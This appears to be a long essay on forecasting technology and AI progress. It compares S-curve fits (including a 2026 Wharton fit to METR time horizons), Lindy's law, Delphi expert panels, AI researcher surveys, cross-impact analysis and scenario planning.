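The Fisher–Pry and Bass models describe adoption, where the market sets the ceiling. A market share can't exceed 100%, so a forecaster using Fisher–Pry only has to estimate the speed and the midpoint. A company using the Bass model can at least count the households that might want its product.

AI capability has no equivalent of the number of households, which limits how far a household product can spread. A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, but that is a limit of the test. The Epoch Capabilities Index has no maximum. A time horizon has no obvious limit either, because people undertake projects that take years.

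Some technologies run into physical limits. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve) gives the example of the airspeed record. Propeller aircraft improved until they approached their limits, and then jets raised the record further. The record stopped at about 3,500 km/h, when the last kind of engine reached its limit and nobody was willing to pay for a faster successor. Someone who fitted an S-curve to propeller aircraft could have estimated their limit correctly and still badly underestimated how fast later aircraft would fly.

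### Why the ceiling is hard to estimate early

On a logistic curve, the growth rate at any moment is

growth rate = r × (1 − h/L)

On a logistic curve, a quantity at 10% of its ceiling is still growing at 90% of its original rate. On a Gompertz curve, the growth rate is k × ln(L/h), which falls much sooner. The table compares growth rates on the two curves, each as a percentage of the rate at 1% of the ceiling.

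| Share of ceiling reached | Logistic growth rate | Gompertz growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 91% | 50% |
| 25% | 76% | 30% |
| 50% | 51% | 15% |
| 90% | 10% | 2% |

Several years of steady exponential growth fit a logistic curve well but are strong evidence against a Gompertz curve with a nearby ceiling. The growth rate of time horizons has risen since 2019, so a single Gompertz curve describes them poorly.

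Suppose time horizons are following a logistic curve and started with a doubling time of 110 days. At 10% of the ceiling, the doubling time would be 122 days. Nobody could confidently detect that 12-day increase, because one estimate of the doubling time moved by nearly three times as much, from 165 to 131 days, when METR changed its tasks in January 2026. But the horizon would then grow from 10% to 50% of the ceiling in less than a year. With a fast-growing technology, forecasters could therefore have only a few months between the first visible signs of a slowdown and the loss of half the growth rate.

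Wagenvoort measured how badly early fits misjudge the ceiling. He generated 10,000 artificial series from a logistic curve with a known ceiling, added modest random noise, and fitted a logistic curve to each series using only the data up to an early point. When the series had reached 5% of the true ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was 40% of the correct value, and half of the estimates lay between 20% and 55% of it. The fits also placed the inflection point about seven years ahead instead of ten. The forecasts were roughly right until the quantity reached about 20% of its ceiling, and then fell increasingly short.

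The early growth rate was much easier to estimate than the ceiling. A low ceiling with slightly faster initial growth fits the early points about as well as a high ceiling with slightly slower growth, so small random errors can change the estimated ceiling a lot. The downward bias lasted until 30% to 40% of the curve was visible. It also appeared with Gompertz curves and other kinds of noise.

Wagenvoort also fitted the curve to the raw values by least squares, which gave even less stable results. The median estimate at 5% of the ceiling improved to 70% of the correct value, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from a fifth of the true ceiling to 20 times it.

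Forecasters can partly correct the bias by simulation. They take the growth rate and noise estimated from the real data, generate artificial series with a known ceiling, and measure how far below that ceiling the fitted estimates fall on average. They then scale up the real estimate to compensate. In Wagenvoort's tests, when growth had reached 5% of the ceiling, the median corrected estimate was about right, and half of the estimates were between 60% and 125% of the correct value. The correction works less well with noisy data, and the noise he estimated for solar capacity was about five times as large as in those tests. It also assumes that growth follows an S-curve with a fixed ceiling, which is the main point in dispute for AI.

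### Hindcasts of S-curves

Wagenvoort also tested S-curves on the historical growth of 120 technologies. For the 68 with enough early data, he made forecasts from the point where each had reached 5% of its final level. Besides the logistic and Gompertz curves, he used the Bertalanffy–Richards curve, a more general formula that he set to be slightly asymmetric. The table converts the median errors into factors, so 3 means a typical forecast was three times too high or too low.

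| Curve | Error at 10% of final level | Error at 50% | Error at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.6 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Gompertz | 1.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Bertalanffy–Richards | 1.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

An error factor of two or three is respectable for forecasts that sometimes reached decades ahead. The Gompertz and Bass forecasts were usually too low, although Wagenvoort hadn't tuned his starting assumptions for the Bass model and drew no strong conclusion about it.

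These tests were easier than a real forecast in two ways. The collection includes only technologies that had reached at least 80% of their ceiling, so it leaves out those that stalled early or are still growing. Wagenvoort also used the full histories to choose the shape of the curve and the range of plausible growth rates. When he applied the method to solar power, which is still growing, he estimated that it had reached between 0.3% and 14% of its eventual level. This means that even with decades of data, the highest plausible ceiling was almost 50 times the lowest.

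Many studies that use S-curves never compare them with a simpler method. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) compares them with ARIMA, a standard statistical method that predicts a series from its own recent values and errors. It uses monthly counts of papers uploaded to the public archive arXiv in 148 research fields. The forecasts look three years ahead, once from the first third of each series and once from the first two-thirds.

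The median errors were nearly the same, at 36% for S-curves and 38% for ARIMA. But the mean error was 985% for S-curves and 50% for ARIMA, because a few S-curve forecasts were wildly wrong. Those forecasts were for fields that hadn't yet grown much. An S-curve must contain a growth spurt, and the fitting program could match the flat data best by placing the spurt just after the last observation.

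This error is the opposite of the one in Wagenvoort's simulations, where the typical forecast was too low. Both errors come from fitting a whole S-curve to a small part of one. S-curves did better with more of the history. On the fields that Glavackij and colleagues set aside for testing, S-curves fitted to two-thirds of the series had a median error of 23%, against 27% for ARIMA. They point out that by then, much of the development worth forecasting had already happened.

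Paper counts measure research activity, which may keep growing after performance stalls. Tsai and colleagues describe a few tests on performance data. In a study of the efficiency of organic light-emitting diodes, the Gompertz curve and the Bass model both did worse than a simple method for very short data series. The logistic curve did worse at predicting the height of concrete skyscrapers than a model that also included progress in concrete. Researchers in such studies often favour a new model of their own, so when that model outperforms the S-curve, the result is weaker evidence than when a plain baseline does.

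This caution also applies to the largest of these performance tests, a 2012 study by Sood, James, Tellis and Zhu. They collected data on 25 technologies in six markets, including car batteries, computer memory, printers and lighting, and measured each by the attribute that mattered most to customers. Their "step and wait" model treats progress as jumps separated by periods with no improvement. They held back the last five years of data, and their model predicted those years with less error than the logistic, Gompertz and Bass curves or Moore's law.

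If progress comes in steps, a flat stretch is weak evidence of a ceiling. A forecaster who fits an S-curve during a flat stretch will conclude that the technology is near its limit, while one who fits it just after a jump will see acceleration. The best score on any AI measure moves in steps because it changes only when a better model appears. Frequent releases make most of these steps small, but the one that came with reasoning models in late 2024 looks large.

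### The Wharton forecast

In February 2026, a team from the Wharton business school used METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models to argue that AI capability was not growing exponentially. METR had reported that its own logistic fits put the inflection point far in the future. The Wharton team fitted a logistic curve to the newer data and dated the inflection point to 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

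A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so an inflection point in June 2025 implies a rough ceiling. METR first estimated time horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 137 minutes for GPT-5, released that August. If the curve was between these two values in June, its ceiling was between about 3 and 4.5 hours.

The result depends heavily on how the team measured error. They chose the curve that minimized the squared error in the time horizon itself, whereas METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon. If a curve gives eight minutes for an older model whose horizon is four minutes, the squared error is 16. If the curve is 10% (13.7 minutes) too low for GPT-5, the squared error is 188. A 10% miss on GPT-5 therefore counts about twelve times as much as a twofold miss on the older model. The years of growth from seconds to minutes have almost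 no effect on the fit, and the handful of models from 2025 determine where it bends.

A logarithmic scale is better here because METR's uncertainty grows with the horizon. An error of 20 minutes is trivial for a model with a five-hour horizon but enormous for one with a four-minute horizon. The scale also affects whether the curve has an inflection point. A logistic curve plotted in hours has one at half its ceiling, but on a logarithmic scale the same curve flattens from the start and has none. Lewis similarly considers METR's and Epoch's charts essentially the same picture on different axes, although one shows a steep exponential and the other a gentle straight line.

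### Two abilities multiplied together

The Wharton team also proposed a more elaborate model, in which capability is the product of two logistic curves, one for base ability, which comes from training on large amounts of text, and one for reasoning ability. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, so rapid progress in reasoning can hide a slowdown in base ability. Their fit put the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024, about two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the inflection point for reasoning at 6 June 2026, four months after they published.

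They proved a theorem about products of this kind. Take k logistic curves with the same steepness and with midpoints a distance α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, and σ is the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. Each factor grows roughly like eˣ well before its midpoint and is nearly constant well after it. The product therefore starts out growing like e^(kx), then grows like e^((k−1)x) once the first factor has levelled off, and the coefficient of x falls by 1 again as each further factor levels off. The theorem makes this precise with upper and lower bounds when the midpoints are far enough apart. After the last midpoint, the product stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself.

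The mathematics is sound, but it assumes a fixed number of factors. If researchers find a third source of improvement as large as reasoning, the product gets another factor and keeps growing. The team acknowledged that their model assumes progress will level off without such a breakthrough, and left others to judge whether one would come. They also called multiplying the abilities only a plausible assumption that would need substantial work to validate.

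The team compared the models by their squared error in predicting time horizons. They conceded that the comparison wasn't fair, because they had fitted the models to different targets and tested them on the same data. Their own models also had more parameters, which makes a close fit easier. They said they only wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast.

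### What the next models did

By the end of 2025, METR had already published a 50% time horizon estimate of around 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't among the team's 15 models. METR's announcement, quoted in the forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, gives a wide interval around that estimate. The table shows the estimate with the first published estimates for two later models.

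| Model | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.5 hours | 6 to 98 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The estimate for Opus 4.5 was slightly above the ceiling implied by the logistic fit, but its interval included that ceiling. Opus 4.6 was a much clearer test. METR announced the model's result on 20 February, according to Blockchain News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New Benchmark* (2026), and the lower end of the interval was above four and a half hours. METR's corrected estimate of about 12 hours is still more than twice the implied ceiling. By September, GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take people about a work week.

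The two-factor model held up longer because it stayed close to METR's exponential forecast until about 3 July 2026, when the exponential began to rise faster. METR's original trend line gives just under six hours for that date. Opus 4.6 had reached twice that in February, so the two-factor forecast was probably too low as well. The models released after June also show no sign of the flattening it predicted.

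Alexander puts the Wharton forecast first in a list of mistaken predictions that a trend was about to flatten. The list also includes United Nations birth-rate projections and official solar power forecasts, which repeatedly made this mistake. These examples show that forecasters can expect a slowdown too early, but Alexander chose them because they were wrong. Kay pointed out that many of the trends that looked impressive in the 1960s did slow down.

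The team later turned their argument into a position paper for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The abstract of *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) repeats the claim that the inflection point has already passed and doesn't mention the longer horizons METR had since measured. It adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

Competing curves can be tested on data that wasn't used to fit them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) did this for four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Reasoning models drove the acceleration. The Wharton team also attributes recent gains to reasoning in its two-factor model, so the two groups agreed about much of the past and disagreed mainly about how long those gains would last.

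Even if an S-curve with a low ceiling has proved wrong, one with a higher ceiling could still be right. If the ceiling were 400 hours, a 40-hour horizon would be only a tenth of the way up, and growth so far would look almost exactly exponential.

### AI development as a series of waves

AI has gone through earlier booms that faded, and a single S-curve can't describe a field that starts growing again. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, therefore add several logistic curves together:

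y(t) = a₀ + a₁/(1 + e^(−(t − m₁)/w₁)) + a₂/(1 + e^(−(t − m₂)/w₂)) + …

Each wave has its own ceiling a, midpoint m and width w, where a larger w means slower growth. The constant a₀ is the starting level. The researchers fitted three waves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023.

| Wave | Midpoint | Systems added by the end of the wave |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1957 | 15 |
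| Second | 1993 | 63 |
| Third | 2024 | 1,665 |

They concluded that AI was developing fastest around 2024, and that the current wave would fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there was a fundamental breakthrough. They expected about twice as many well-known systems by 2040 as in 2023. A single logistic curve fitted to AI papers on arXiv gave a midpoint in late 2024, which they took as confirmation.

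The data count notable AI systems rather than measure their capability. A new model counts as one system whether it is slightly better than its predecessor or ten times better, and companies could release fewer notable models while making each much more capable. Growth in the Epoch index and in METR's time horizon sped up during 2024, the year when growth on the S-curve is fastest, and the time horizon was still growing fast in 2026. This doesn't refute a forecast about the number of systems, but it undermines the researchers' conclusion that AI is unlikely to surpass humans in every respect in the foreseeable future.

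The close fit is also, by itself, weak evidence for fading waves. The three-wave model accounted for 99.96% of the variation in the data, compared with 98.5% for one logistic curve and 94.5% for an exponential. But Jin and colleagues measured this on the same data they used to fit the model, which has ten adjustable parameters. A formula that economists use to describe accelerating financial bubbles accounted for 99.95%, and the two were practically tied on a standard score that penalizes extra parameters.

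Like any forecast from an early S-curve, the forecast for the third wave depends on a ceiling that is hard to estimate. According to the fit, the wave had reached about 42% of its ceiling when the data ended in 2023, but that percentage is calculated from the estimated ceiling. If the true ceiling were five times as high, the wave would have been at about 8%, a level at which Wagenvoort found that fits are badly biased. The forecast is also doubtful because the separate fits for research fields put the peak rate of new papers on language processing in early 2022, before ChatGPT appeared.

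### The rule that a trend lasts as long again

Alexander proposes that people who don't claim to understand what drives AI progress should, by default, expect a trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. This rule is known as Lindy's law. He uses geysers as an example. A geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago is very unlikely to erupt in the next hour, but one that last erupted ten minutes ago could well erupt again soon.

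The rule follows from assuming that an observer arrives at a random moment in the life of the trend. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A trend that is t years old will last at least s more years if that share is no greater than t/(t + s), so

probability of lasting at least s more years = t/(t + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it lasts another seven years is 7/14, or 50%. The chance that it lasts another two is 7/9, so the chance that it ends sooner is 22%, the figure he gives. The median remaining lifetime is seven years, but the average under this formula is infinite because a few trends last extremely long.

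The answer depends on when the trend began. The next table applies the formula to three possible starting dates.

| Starting point | Age in 2026 | Median time remaining | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a research field, 1956 | 70 years | 70 years | 3% |
| The era of scaling, 2019 | 7 years | 7 years | 22% |
| Faster growth with reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 2 years | 50% |

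Alexander's own wording supports a recent starting date, because he says the median time until a mysterious trend changes shape should be the time since its last change. By Epoch's measurements, that change came in 2024. Even the 50% in the last row includes the chance of another acceleration, so it isn't the chance of a slowdown.

The assumption of a random arrival is doubtful too. Unusually fast progress and unusually high investment prompted large numbers of people to ask how long AI progress will last. The rule overestimates the time remaining if such conditions tend to come late in a boom, and underestimates it if they come early, as they might when success attracts money that pays for more progress.

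The rule is still useful for checking forecasts that give a date for the slowdown without a reason. A confident forecast that a seven-year-old trend will end this year needs evidence beyond the fact that all growth ends. But the rule also implies even odds that this trend will have changed by 2033, so it doesn't support confident extrapolation over decades either.

### How to support an estimate of the ceiling

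Astral Codex Ten presents the rule as a fallback and recommends modelling the process behind the trend where possible. In an epidemic, for example, a forecaster can estimate how fast the disease spreads, how quickly people recover and how many are susceptible. The number of susceptible people, which limits total cases, can be estimated before case growth starts to slow.

To support a predicted ceiling on AI capability, a forecaster would need to identify a specific cause, such as a limit on computing power, money or training data, and measure that limit independently of the capability curve. The forecaster would also need evidence of how strongly capability depends on the limited input. For instance, a shortage of new text would matter less if companies could train models on problems whose answers a program can check.

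The 2026 forum post *METR Time Horizons* notes that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The proposed explanation is reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on scored tasks. While reinforcement learning takes up a small part of a company's computing budget, the company can increase it much faster than the budget as a whole. Once it takes up a large part, it can grow only about as fast as total spending on computing.

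The ceiling here is known in advance, as with a market share, because no method can use more than 100% of the computing budget. Reaching it would end the extra growth from the reallocation, but progress could continue at the slower rate. METR's most recent doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by autumn 2026. If it doesn't appear in 2027 either, a forecaster who knows how the companies divide their computing budgets could tell whether reinforcement learning still had room to grow or the explanation was wrong.

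## What do expert panels and scenarios add?

A fitted curve uses only past values of the quantity it describes. People who work on a technology may know about things that haven't affected those values yet, such as a failed experiment or a change in how a company divides its computing budget. But experts disagree, and someone has to combine their opinions into a forecast. The best-known way to do this is the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds.

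### How a Delphi study works

Dayé (2018), in *How to train your oracle*, traces the Delphi method to experiments that logicians and mathematicians ran at RAND in the early 1950s on how well groups of experts could predict. Gordon (2016), in *The Delphi Method*, recalls that a little-known RAND project combined horse-racing experts' tips, because the results came in within a day.

The first published Delphi study looked up to 50 years ahead. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, describe how they approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. They formed six panels, on subjects such as automation, space and future weapons, and each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart. The rounds for the panel on scientific breakthroughs went as follows:

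1. The organizers asked an open question about which inventions and discoveries were both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. They condensed the replies into 49 items.
2. For each item, the experts spread their probability over several future periods. From this the organizers worked out the year by which each expert gave the item a 50% chance of happening.
3. The organizers announced that the panel broadly agreed on 10 items and invited objections. They chose 17 of the others for further questions, reworded some that seemed ambiguous, and asked anyone with an unusually early or late date to explain it.
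4. For items that were still unsettled, the organizers presented the majority's view with the minority's reasons for disagreeing, and asked for new dates.

The table shows the median date for two items in each of the last three rounds, with the lower and upper quartiles in brackets. A quarter of the answers were earlier than the lower quartile, and a quarter were later than the upper one.

| Round | Chemical control of hereditary defects | Wide use of drugs that change personality |
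|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2050 (1984–2050) |
| 3 | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1980–2033) |
| 4 | 2000 (1990–2010) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

The experts' estimates moved closer together on both items. On personality drugs, the median also moved 67 years earlier, even though the minority in the last round had argued for a later date because research had barely begun and the public would object. Gordon and Helmer suspected that clearer wording had helped narrow the ranges, but were even less sure why the medians had moved.

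Anonymity keeps a forceful member from swaying the group and lets experts change their minds without backing down in front of colleagues. Experts still learn what the others know through feedback, and because the organizers summarize the reasons, an eloquent expert has no advantage. But this gives the organizers a good deal of influence. In the 1964 study, they dropped 22 of the science panel's 49 items after the second round, and Gordon and Helmer later thought they should have explored more of the minority opinions.

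### RAND's experiments with students

In 1968 RAND tested whether the procedure made groups more accurate. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports ten experiments with 14 groups of 11 to 30 students from the University of California, Los Angeles. The students estimated almanac-style quantities whose true values only the experimenters knew. They gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions.

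More often than not, face-to-face discussion made a group's estimate less accurate, while anonymous feedback made it more accurate. But the advantage of feedback was slight, and later experiments produced much larger gains in other ways, such as using bigger groups or giving them more information.

Much of the benefit comes from taking the median. If the true answer is higher than the median, the median is closer to it than the half of the answers that fall below the median. The same reasoning applies if the true answer is lower. The median is therefore always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers, and it is usually closer than most of them. In Dalkey's data, the average error kept falling as groups grew to 29 people, the largest size he tried.

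Dalkey also measured how students changed their answers after seeing the group's answers. The size of the change depended on how far a student's first answer was from the group's median, which could be conformity. But it also depended on how far the first answer was from the truth, which the students hadn't been told. This suggests that students who knew less were more willing to change their answers, and that feedback therefore gave more influence to those who knew more.

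These results may not carry over to forecasting. Some of the students partly remember the answer to an almanac question, so pooling their answers pools real knowledge. Experts estimating the date of a future invention have no answer to remember, and they may all share a mistaken assumption that skews their estimates in the same direction, which taking the median would not correct.

### The 1964 forecasts of AI

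The 1964 study included several forecasts about AI. The automation panel's final median date for a machine that would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150 was 1990, with quartiles of 1984 and 2000. The study shows the dates for two other AI items only as bars on a chart, but it lists the items in order of their medians and prints some neighbouring dates. The panel's median must therefore lie between 1974 and 1979 for a machine that translates with correct grammar, and between 1979 and 1990 for automated interpretation of medical symptoms. The science panel expected translation sooner, between 1971 and 1975.

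The panels' forecasts did well by a lenient test, which counts a forecast as correct if a machine did the job for some restricted kind of case. In 1977 a Canadian system called METEO began translating weather bulletins from English into French, and by 1979 a Stanford program called MYCIN was choosing treatments for some bacterial infections about as well as specialists.

A stricter test requires machines to handle ordinary cases well enough for general use. Grammatical translation of everyday text became widely available around 2016, when Google switched to neural networks, about 40 years later than the panels' median dates. Doctors never used MYCIN routinely, and in 1990 no program could interpret symptoms across medicine. A minority of the automation panel had predicted a delay, partly because some symptoms are hard to express in numbers.

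The forecast about IQ tests failed by any reasonable standard. The panel's final wording required the machine to answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The first widely used models that could do so appeared in 2023, more than two decades after the panel's upper-quartile date. Albright's later finding that forecasts about computing were unusually accurate therefore doesn't extend to these AI forecasts, unless they are graded leniently.

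The history of this item also shows how changing the question can bring a panel to agreement. The organizers first asked the experts when computing machines would become the most significant source of intelligence on earth, and about a quarter answered "never". The organizers replaced that question with the IQ test, and the median became 1995. After they explained what "comprehends" meant, the median became 1990. Gordon and Helmer present this as successfully removing ambiguity. But a machine could pass an IQ test without being the most significant intelligence on earth, so the later answers are weak evidence about the original question.

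Looking back, Gordon counts automatic translation among the study's successes, along with organ transplants and oral contraceptives. Bauman's (2020) short RAND review, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, also counts translation as correct. Both consider only whether a development has happened, not whether it happened on time. This standard favors expert panels, since Fye and colleagues found that experts were better than quantitative methods at predicting whether an event would occur, but worse at predicting when. However, a translation machine in 2016 would not have helped a planner who had to act by 1980.

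Gordon lists fusion power, regional weather control and general immunization against infections among the panel's misses. The median forecasts were 1986, 1990 and 1994, respectively, and the upper quartile was 2000 for each. At least three-quarters of the answers put each development in 2000 or earlier, but none had arrived by then.

### Experts against a simple trend

Population was one of the few quantities the 1964 panels forecast that could also have been extrapolated. Their median forecast for 2000 was 5.1 billion people, up from about 3.1 billion in 1963. Growth at 2% a year, roughly the rate at the time, would have given 6.4 billion. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so extrapolation was much closer.

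The population panel expected growth to slow as birth control spread, and it did, but later than they thought. They forecast about 8 billion people in 2100, and the world passed that number in 2022. Expecting a slowdown made their forecast worse than the trend line for the first several decades, but continuing the 2% trend to 2100 would give about 47 billion people, which no demographer now expects. Anyone who expects AI progress to slow faces the same difficulty, because they can be right about why it will slow without knowing when.

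### How much is agreement worth?

When the 1964 organizers repeated a question, the gap between the quartiles typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original size. It shrank least on the automation panel, to about 73%. The remaining disagreement grew with distance into the future. For an event whose median date was x years away, Gordon and Helmer found that the quartiles were on average at about

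2x/3 and 5x/3 years from the present.

Under this rule, an event with a median of 2000, 36 years away, would have quartiles of 1988 and 2024. For the IQ machine, whose median was 26 years away, they would be 1981 and 2007. The actual quartiles were 1984 and 2000, so the panel agreed more closely than usual, but the date it predicted turned out to be far too early.

The quartiles show how much the experts disagree about their central estimates, not how uncertain each expert is. To measure each expert's uncertainty, the organizers asked some panels for the years by which an event would be 50% and 90% likely. The 90% date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% date. At that ratio, a 50% date of 1990 for the IQ machine corresponds to a 90% date of about 2011, which was still too early.

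Ten years after the first study, RAND published Sackman's (1974) *Delphi Assessment*, a severe attack on the method. Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies and related works and compared usual practice with professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. He argued that organizers chose experts unsystematically, asked vague questions and accepted snap judgements on complex issues. In his view, showing people the majority's answer and asking them to reconsider produced conformity through suggestion, which organizers then reported as consensus. He also cited considerable evidence that experts' answers were often indistinguishable from laypeople's. He recommended that companies and governments stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had validated it.

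Sackman's strongest argument is that hardly anyone had checked Delphi forecasts against events, although hundreds of studies had appeared by 1974. His evidence about accuracy is weaker, because he judged the studies mainly by their procedures. He acknowledged that he had suggested, but not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable, and he didn't compare the method with alternatives such as trend extrapolation. Gordon and Helmer had answered some of Sackman's objections in 1964. They conceded that many of their questions were ambiguous and that experts had answered outside their own fields, but argued that such problems are at least as common in traditional uses of expert judgement.

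A later review of a 1969 Delphi forecast supports Sackman's doubts. Kreling's *Should we trust the oracle?* describes how researchers asked the original contributors to assess their predictions. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

In 1976, the historian George Wise compared 1,556 predictions that Americans had published between 1890 and 1940 with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular field. Predictions about the effects of a technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Wise's forecasters weren't in Delphi panels and had no feedback, so his study doesn't test the Delphi method. But it undermines the assumption that a panel of specialists will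 forecast better than a panel of well-informed outsiders.

A forecast can also change the outcome. If a respected panel announces that a machine will probably exist by 2030, investors may pay for it. One of the 1964 panellists objected that this makes such forecasts circular. Gordon and Helmer replied with a short piece of mathematics. Let f(x) be the probability that the event happens if the panel announces a probability of x. A consistent forecast is a number for which

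f(x) = x

Suppose an event has a 40% chance of happening if a panel announces no forecast, and announcing a probability of x raises that chance to 0.4 + 0.5x. If the panel announces 40%, the true probability becomes 60%, so the forecast is wrong. If it announces 80%, the true probability is also 80%. An accurate forecast like this always exists if the true probability has no sudden jumps as the announced one changes. To find it, the panel must know how people will react to the announcement, which may be harder to predict than the technology.

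### Panels and surveys on AI

By the early 1970s, researchers were applying the Delphi method to AI itself. *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) reported one such study, presented at the field's main international conference. Like the 1964 study, it combined forecasts of the technology with judgements about its social effects. Wise found that forecasters were less reliable on social effects than on the technology.

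Gruetzemacher and colleagues used Delphi in 2020 to decide how to study AI progress rather than to forecast it directly. They invited 32 people, mostly with experience in economics or in forecasting technology or AI, and 15 took part. In the first round, the experts proposed research questions and forecasting methods. Four facilitators merged similar proposals and returned them for comment. Then 12 of the experts rated each one from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

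The experts wanted researchers to consider a wide range of methods. They thought statistical methods, such as trend extrapolation, were more promising than judgement-based ones, but saw benefits in combining the two. One of their highest priorities was checking earlier forecasts, including those whose forecast period hadn't ended. The proposed research questions averaged 3.83 for importance and 3.35 for feasibility. With 12 raters, small differences between methods mean little. The ratings are also weaker evidence than the hindcasts described earlier, because they reflect what forecasters believed would work, while the hindcasts measured how well methods had done.

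Most forecasts by AI researchers come from surveys that question each person once. Respondents don't see each other's answers, so they can't learn from one another, but they also don't feel pressure to agree with the majority. Surveys can also reach far more people than a Delphi panel, which typically has 15 to 35 members. Gordon points out that one Delphi panel's results don't predict what even another panel would say.

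The largest surveys of this kind are by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts. They asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022 the combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2060. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, conducted after the release of ChatGPT, that date was 2047. A forecast that moves 13 years in one year is a poor basis for long-term plans, although the researchers had good reason to react to what they had just seen.

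The 2023 survey asked some respondents instead when it would be possible to automate every occupation fully. Their combined answers did not reach a 50% chance until 2116. The two questions are nearly equivalent, since machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job. Yet the resulting dates were 69 years apart, more than five times the change between the two surveys. The organizers of a Delphi study might have shown the experts both dates and asked them to explain the difference, but a one-shot survey has no later round in which to do this.

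The surveys also questioned different samples of researchers, and the 2023 survey drew on more conferences, so it is hard to tell how far individuals changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by repeatedly questioning the same experts, in a panel started in 2025. The organizers of such a panel can track each member's accuracy and later give more weight to those who did well. Repeated questioning doesn't guarantee good forecasts, though, and forecasters whom the institute surveyed were too cautious about METR's time horizon.

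### Cross-impact analysis

Experts usually forecast one event at a time, but events affect each other. The 1964 weapons panel gave dates for both normal development and a crash programme, and it thought a crash programme would at least halve the wait for more than half of the weapons. The panels' forecasts also depended on one another, but nobody combined them into one calculation. The population panel thought food shortages would limit improvements in the death rate, while the science panel expected factories to make synthetic protein and the automation panel doubted that food would reach everyone who needed it.

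Cross-impact analysis, which forecasters developed in the late 1960s, is a way to do so. Experts estimate the probability of each event, and then how that probability would change if each of the other events happened. Suppose a panel considers two events:

- A: a much cheaper kind of AI chip reaches the market by 2029. The panel gives this a probability of 40%.
- B: an AI system can complete a software project that would take a person a year, by 2030. The panel gives this a probability of 50%.

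The panel also says that B would be 80% likely if A happened. The probability of B without A then follows from the rule

P(B) = P(A) × P(B if A) + P(not A) × P(B if not A)

With these numbers, 0.5 = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × P(B if not A), so the last probability must be 0.18/0.6, or 30%. The four possible outcomes have these probabilities:

| | B happens | B doesn't happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A happens | 32% | 8% | 40% |
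| A doesn't happen | 18% | 42% | 60% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Treating the two events as unrelated would give a 20% probability (0.4 × 0.5) that both happen, instead of 32%. The calculation also exposes inconsistent estimates. If the panel had said that B was 45% likely without the chip, the overall probability of B would have to be 59%, not 50%, and the experts would need to revise at least one of their estimates. In 2029, the forecast for B can change to 80% if the chip has arrived or 30% if it hasn't, without another survey.

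Ten events require 90 judgements about how one event affects another, and thirty require 870. These judgements don't determine the probability of every combination, because ten events can turn out in 1,024 different ways and the effect of two events together may differ from the sum of their individual effects. Analysts therefore often use a computer to simulate the future thousands of times. In each run, the computer randomly selects whether an event happens, adjusts the probabilities of the others and moves on to the next.

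The results are only as good as the experts' estimates, and people find conditional probabilities hard to judge. They are also easy to mistake for causal effects. The panel may think B more likely after A partly because heavy investment would produce both. A government that subsidized the chip could bring about A without raising the probability of B anywhere near 80%.

### Scenarios and triggers

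Planners often need specific situations to prepare for more than they need a probability. In scenario planning, they describe several possible futures in detail and ask how a decision would turn out in each. Shell made the method famous in the early 1970s, when its planners described a future in which oil producers restricted supply and prices rose sharply, as happened in 1973.

A common way to build scenarios starts with a decision. Suppose a government agency has to choose how many people to hire to test AI systems. Its planners list the forces that could affect the choice and pick two that are important and very uncertain. These might be whether spending on computing keeps growing and whether AI's gains on tasks that a program can check carry over to other kinds of work. Combining the two possible outcomes of each gives four scenarios. The planners describe how each might come about, then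 look for a hiring plan that works acceptably in all four, or one that they can change cheaply.

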